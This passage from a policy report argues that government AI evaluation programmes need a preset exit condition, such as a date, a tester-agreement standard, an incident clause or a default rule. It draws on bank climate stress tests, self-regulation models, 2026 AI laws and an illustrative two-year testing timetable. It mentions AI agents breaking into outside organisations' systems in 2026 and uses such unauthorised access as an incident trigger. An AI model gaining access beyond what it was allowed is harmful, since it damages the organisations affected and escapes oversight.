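| **Expectations already written** | Guide of 2020 | Statement of 2019 | Drafts of 2021 and 2022 | Testing framework of 2018 |
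| **Deadlines** | Set for each bank, then made binding | Six months to write a plan, no common date for carrying it out | None | Usually a test at least every three years |
| **Repetition** | The ECB's account lists one climate stress test | No second joint exercise listed by September 2025 | No second pilot apparent | Required by law |
| **Political support** | Enough for the ECB to keep enforcing in 2026 | No respondent opposed regulatory action in 2025 | Lost in 2025 | Enough to pass a law |
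| **Final form** | Expectations, with binding orders for banks that fall behind | More detailed expectations | Guidance withdrawn | Compulsory tests and follow-up |

Deadlines fit the outcomes better than legal power does. The two cases with dated duties ended with something an authority can enforce, while Britain has a date only for a plan and the United States had none. Legal power alone does not explain the differences, because the American agencies also had ample authority over banks and used it to withdraw the principles. The deadlines may still be a sign of an authority's determination more than a cause of the result, because an authority that already intends to enforce its expectations is also more likely to set deadlines.

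Few of the climate exercises were repeated. The Bank of England gave a sensible reason for waiting, but by September 2025 it had waited more than three years. An authority that intends to learn from successive rounds therefore can't assume there will be a second.

### Whether the exercises led to the rules

Firmer requirements followed the exercises in three cases out of four, but supervisors in the euro area, Britain and the United States had already decided that banks should manage climate risk more carefully. Euro area and British supervisors had put their expectations in writing before their main climate exercises, and American regulators had published drafts before their pilot. The exercises may have supplied evidence for a policy the supervisors had already chosen.

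In the euro area, the test and the thematic review helped the ECB decide what to tell each bank, so the exercise probably affected what banks had to do and by when. It did not create the ECB's expectations or its power to enforce them.

In Britain, the exercise's clearest effect was to weaken the case for a new capital rule, because it gave the Bank good evidence that results from firms' models differed too much to support one. The PRA attributed its 2025 revision to firms' requests for clarity, new international standards and a better understanding of climate risk since 2019. The exercise presumably contributed to that understanding, but so did six years of ordinary supervision and research. In the United States, the pilot has had no visible effect on the rules. A voluntary method passed directly into law only in cybersecurity.

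Counting the cases proves very little. If exercises made no difference and each subject had an even chance of ending up with firmer requirements anyway, at least three of the four would still do so 31 per cent of the time. If supervision of new risks tends to become stricter in general, that probability would be higher. It would be 65 per cent if each subject had a 70 per cent chance.

The cases are not independent, although even those figures assume they are. The ECB was involved in two of them, and the three climate exercises used scenarios from the same international network. The cases are also well known, and researchers are much less likely to study a pilot that an authority forgot. The comparison includes no risk that went to binding rules without an exercise, so it cannot show whether exercises speed up rules or delay them.

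The cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because all four began with authorities that already supervised the participants, and many public AI institutes lack that advantage. Even the ECB needed a guide, a stress test, a review, letters and binding decisions before it charged its first bank, so a voluntary AI exercise is unlikely to lead to enforceable duties without a separate political decision.

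More cases would help. The Bank of England ran earlier exploratory scenarios on low interest rates and liquidity, and tracing what it required of banks afterwards would at least show how one authority has treated different risks.

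## Fixing in advance how the exploratory stage ends

In the climate and cybersecurity cases, deadlines predicted what followed better than legal power did. A government that wants its AI exercises to lead to rules should therefore choose an exit condition before the first exercise starts, meaning a date or finding that will end the exploratory stage and start the next one. Without an exit condition, the stage continues until somebody decides to stop it, and few of the people involved have much reason to do so.

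### Why a temporary stage can last

Developers gain from every year a rule is delayed. If a rule would cost a developer $40 million a year, a three-year delay saves $120 million. The developer can spend part of that on exercises, reports and meetings and still save a lot of money.

Officials have their own reasons to prolong the exploratory stage. They can announce participants and milestones while the scheme is voluntary, but once they propose a rule they have to answer objections and may be sued. They are also more likely to be blamed for a bad rule than for another round of tests.

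The method never seems ready either. Each round of tests reveals faults in the last one, and AI models change in between. METR's 2026 corrections to its time horizons were sensible, but a government that waits for such corrections to stop will wait for as long as AI keeps improving. All this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

### When voluntary action replaces a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of how firms use voluntary action to prevent regulation. In the model, consumers can get a law only through political action, which takes time and money. Firms can prevent the law by restraining themselves first, so that consumers no longer find it worth pursuing.

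Suppose a law on AI safeguards would be worth $100 million to the public, and winning it would take a campaign costing $30 million. The public would gain $70 million overall, so it campaigns. Now suppose developers voluntarily make improvements worth $75 million. The law would add only $25 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so the campaign stops. In general, voluntary action prevents the law when

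*V* > *B* − *c*,

where *V* is the value of the voluntary improvements to the public, *B* the value of the law and *c* the cost of getting it passed.

In this example, both sides benefit. The public has $75 million instead of $70 million, and the developers avoid the more expensive parts of the law. But if the campaign would cost $90 million, developers need to offer only a little over $10 million. The public is still no worse off than if it had campaigned, though it gets about a tenth of what the law would have provided.

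The good outcome also depends on the public knowing what the improvements are worth. If they seem to be worth $75 million but are worth only $20 million, the public has given up a net $70 million for $20 million. The improvements also have to last, and a developer could quietly drop them once the campaign ends. An exploratory exercise with published findings would help the public judge their value and, if repeated, check whether they have lasted.

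There is some evidence that the threat of regulation matters. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut toxic chemical releases more when this threat grew, as measured by the membership of conservation groups. That measure is indirect, since members can also organise boycotts. Innes and Sam (2008) list avoiding boycotts, reducing inspections and lowering future liability as possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts. They add that a firm may want stricter standards because these raise its rivals' costs, so a volunteer is not always trying to prevent a rule.

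In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) presents a model in which government-sponsored voluntary schemes may be weak tools, used because political opposition has made a stronger one, such as an environmental tax, impossible. Earlier work had treated these schemes as a cheap and superior substitute for clumsy regulation. On Lyon's account, the existence of a voluntary scheme may be a sign that firms don't fear a law.

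For most of 2026, the United States looked more like Lyon's case. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans and incident reports, and the bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The June order on early access to models explicitly did not impose mandatory licensing.

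The threat grew in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A month later, the companies in the White House accord agreed dates for some of their commitments. The timing fits the theory, but the companies had signed the accord in September, and the summer's AI break-ins had already put pressure on them.

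If the law sets the condition for ending the exploratory stage, the public has to win its campaign only once. The rule then takes effect automatically when the condition is met, and developers who want to avoid it have to pay for a campaign to repeal it.

### Where current laws and proposals stand

As of early December 2026, the main arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Status | What ends the lenient or voluntary stage |
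|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | A date in the law, which passed in August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with fines generally deferred | The ministry's decision, after at least one year |
| Illinois audit law | Enacted | A date in the law: audits start in 2028 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, no progress since 2025 | A plan for permanent rules, which Congress may ignore |
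| White House accord | Six companies signed | Nothing |
| US review of models before release | Voluntary, terms not public | Nothing that outsiders can check |
| British testing | By agreement with developers | Nothing |

#### Dates in law

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce them. 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화*, a report for ZDNet Korea, describe the Commission's enforcement powers as starting in August 2026. The powers began without anyone having to decide that providers or testers were ready, and an exploratory exercise needs to end the same way. The year in between was not itself such an exercise, since the duties were binding and providers had no common scenario to work through.

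Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and new laws in California set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The California process complements the Illinois requirement, because setting a date for compulsory audits is of little use if nobody has established who is competent to carry them out.

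A federal law could still override a state's date. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would require the largest developers to have independent audits and report incidents. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

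#### South Korea's open-ended grace period

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. The month before, the science ministry refused to suspend the law's duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The grace period is "at least one year" with no maximum, so fines could begin in late January 2027 or much later. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written before the law took effect, called the period "multi-year" and quoted ministry documents describing its intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

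The ministry is also generally deferring fact-finding investigations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. For an exploratory stage, this is worse than deferring fines, because an authority can find out how well firms comply without fining them, but it will learn little over the year if it doesn't investigate.

Companies like the arrangement. In October, Amazon's head of AI and data policy for the region called a first year of guidance before enforcement "the right order" and said he often cites South Korea to other governments (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). He argues, reasonably, that duties work best once standards and guidance exist. But Amazon also benefits from every month without fines, so its approval is not evidence that the year has prepared anyone for enforcement.

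#### A bill that ends in a report

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), comes closest to writing an exploratory stage into American law. It would require developers to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and forbid them to release an advanced system unless they do, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It would not make release depend on a good result.

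The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme and 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including standards, certification and licensing. It would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

This design has two weaknesses. If the department used its full 90 days, it would have only 270 left to test the systems, analyse the results and write the plan, so the first version would rest on a single hurried round of testing. More seriously, Congress would not have to act on the plan. It could receive seven annual versions, vote on none of them and let the programme expire, which would leave developers with fewer duties than they had at the start.

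The bill is still far from becoming law. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025 as the latest action, and the bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A much larger draft from Senator Blackburn's office also includes the idea, with sections on an obligation to participate and an evaluation programme under nearly the same headings.

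#### Arrangements without an end

The White House accord of 29 September has deadlines but no exit condition. Its signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Neither deadline is for turning the commitments into law.

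The accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering binding rules, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, but no decision is tied to that report or to the plan in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

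Outsiders know even less about the voluntary review of models before release. The June order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The benchmarks are classified, and the NSA administers them (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in August the government was keeping the framework private too, which annoyed smaller developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting legislation. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the terms on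 which the scheme will end, and the government could easily drop an exit condition that nobody outside can read.

Britain still tests AI by agreement, and the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. AISI can therefore improve its methods indefinitely without the improvements having any legal effect.

### Choosing an exit condition

#### A fixed date

A fixed end date is easy to write and hard to misunderstand. Developers can plan for it, and nobody has to agree first that the science is mature. Its main weakness is that the date may arrive before a usable test is ready. The authority would then have to enforce the rule with a poor test or quietly ignore it.

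Governments usually evade a deadline by postponing it, often for a respectable reason. In November 2026 South Korea's finance ministry said it planned to tax digital assets from 2029 instead of 2027. The reason given in CNA's *South Korea to introduce taxes on digital assets in 2029* (2026) is that exchanges of information with the United States would begin only in 2029, and that taxing earlier could put the domestic market at a disadvantage. An AI ministry could similarly justify waiting for another country's testing standards. A law can make postponement harder by requiring a vote and a published reason each time, and by limiting how long each postponement lasts.

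#### A measured standard of method

The alternative is to end the exploratory stage once the tests meet a numerical standard. Agreement between independent testers is a natural measure, since a penalty is hard to defend if a second tester would have reached the opposite verdict. The end of the stage would then depend on progress on the problem that justified it.

It is also the easiest to manipulate. Suppose two testers each label 100 transcripts and each calls 90 of them safe. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 transcripts, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agreement rate of 90 per cent is thus much less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, allows for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the testers achieved:

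(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

An authority in a hurry could meet a limit on disagreement between testers by choosing tasks that every model fails, or by giving both testers the same software. A developer that wants delay could give one tester slower access or fewer tools. Even when two testers agree, their results can be wrong because they share a bad definition of success. Meeting a standard of method should therefore never be the only way to end the exploratory stage, because the rule would never take effect if the standard were never met.

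#### A serious incident

Incidents lead to new laws. Crowell & Moring, for example, say recent break-ins by AI agents helped prompt a wave of state legislation. An incident clause written beforehand lets lawmakers choose the response calmly instead of in the week after a disaster.

Whether an incident would end the exploratory stage depends on how "incident" is defined. If unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers counts, the events of July 2026 would have ended the stage before it began. If the threshold is as high as the one in Anthropic's draft bill, they almost certainly would not have. Making an incident the trigger also gives a developer a reason to hide one or call it something else, which undermines the candour the exercise was meant to encourage. Waiting for harm also fits poorly with the programme's purpose of finding dangers beforehand.

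For these reasons, an incident works better as a trigger for early action than as the only way to end the exploratory stage. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could use this power whether or not any exercise had finished.

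#### A default rule

A default rule takes effect unless lawmakers vote to change it. Many British regulations already work roughly this way. Ministers make them, and they stand unless either House of Parliament rejects them, usually within 40 days. The advantage is that the side that wants no rule no longer benefits from delay and deadlock.

It is difficult to decide how strict the default should be. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. That would give developers a very strong reason to support an agency, perhaps even one with no staff. A default this severe is also less likely to pass, and a later Congress would face great pressure to repeal it. A mild default is safer from repeal, but developers may be content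 to let it take effect.

How long a default lasts also matters. A House draft of June 2026 would have frozen state AI laws for three years, after which the states would have regained their powers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had opposed, was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the draft. He objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The same objection would apply to a three-year exploratory stage.

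One law can use the four conditions for different purposes. A date can end the stage, a measured standard can determine which of two rules follows, and a serious incident can bring the date forward. If the law already contains both rules, neither needs another vote.

### A specimen two-year timetable

This timetable is an illustration with invented numbers. In it, a law already requires five developers to take part and answer truthfully, and they use the instruction sheet described earlier, with its 40 government tasks and a reference model.

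| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authority publishes the limit on disagreement and both versions of the rule that will follow. Developers freeze their models and round 1 starts. |
| 3 | Developers send their returns. Two independent testers start to run the tasks on the frozen models. |
| 8 | The authority publishes a report on round 1, including every gap between the testers and its likely cause. |
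| 10 | The authority fixes the tasks and definitions for round 2. |
| 12 | Developers freeze their current models and round 2 starts. |
| 15 | Developers send their returns and the testers start again. |
| 20 | The authority publishes a second report, which states whether the testers met the limit. |
| 24 | The exploratory stage ends. |

Each tester makes the usual 240 attempts with each model. The testers get the same tasks and definition of success, but build their own set-ups and do not see each other's results until both have finished. In round 2, their success rates must be within 10 percentage points of each other for at least four of the five models.

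A stricter limit would fail good testers. If a model succeeds in about 40 per cent of attempts, two equally good testers would get results more than 10 points apart by chance about one time in 40. Across five models, at least one such gap would appear in roughly one round in eight, so the limit allows one exception. Two or more would appear by chance in fewer than one round in 100. A limit of 5 points would be unworkable with this number of attempts, because equally good testers would exceed it by chance for about one model in four.

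At least 20 of the 40 tasks must be ones that the reference model solves in some attempts but not in others, so that the authority can't meet the limit with tasks that are trivially easy or impossible. The dry run will show which tasks qualify.

The results might look like this.

| Model | Round 1: testers' success rates | Gap | Round 2: testers' success rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 41% and 58% | 17 | 55% and 61% | 6 |
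| Developer 2 | 22% and 30% | 8 | 34% and 31% | 3 |
| Developer 3 | 9% and 12% | 3 | 15% and 19% | 4 |
| Developer 4 | 36% and 51% | 15 | 48% and 60% | 12 |
| Developer 5 | 63% and 49% | 14 | 66% and 62% | 4 |
| Reference model | 25% and 37% | 12 | 33% and 36% | 3 |

In round 1, the testers' results are within 10 points of each other for only two of the five developers' models, but that round doesn't count towards the exit. The authority uses it to find out why the testers' results differ, much as rescoring the transcripts showed how developer R defined success. In round 2, the results for four models are within the limit, which is enough to meet the exit condition. The gap for developer 4's model still needs an explanation before anyone relies on either tester's figure.

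The reference model is needed because the developers' models changed between the rounds. Without it, the smaller gaps in round 2 could simply mean that the new models were easier to test. The reference model stayed the same, and its gap also fell, from 12 points to 3, which suggests that the method improved.

What happens at month 24 depends on the limit:

- **If the testers met it,** developers must have an approved tester run the tasks before each major release. A success rate above a published level leads to further testing, and a confirmed danger leads to an order to repair it.
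- **If they missed it,** the law sets no level for success rates. Developers must still test their models, keep the records, report serious dangers and repair confirmed ones. When the authority decides which models need further testing, it uses the higher of the two testers' figures. A third round follows within six months, and the first version of the rule replaces the second as soon as a round meets the limit.

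Neither outcome leads back to the exploratory stage. Using the higher figure matters most if a developer has caused the disagreement. If developer 4 had slowed down one tester's access, it would have lowered that tester's result, but the authority would still have acted on the 60 per cent. A developer whose model really is at 48 per cent would face some unnecessary testing, which gives it a reason to help the testers find out why they disagree.

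The second version of the rule takes effect early if a participating developer's model gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. It then applies from 30 days after the national cybersecurity agency confirms the incident. The remaining rounds continue, because the authority still needs to know whether the tests work. Because a separate agency confirms the incident, neither the developer nor the authority running the exercise can decide that it was too small to count.

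Lawmakers have four months after the second report to amend either version. They may postpone the end of the stage once, by up to six months, if they vote to do so and publish a reason. A later legislature can always repeal the law, but its members would have to vote for repeal with the second report already public.
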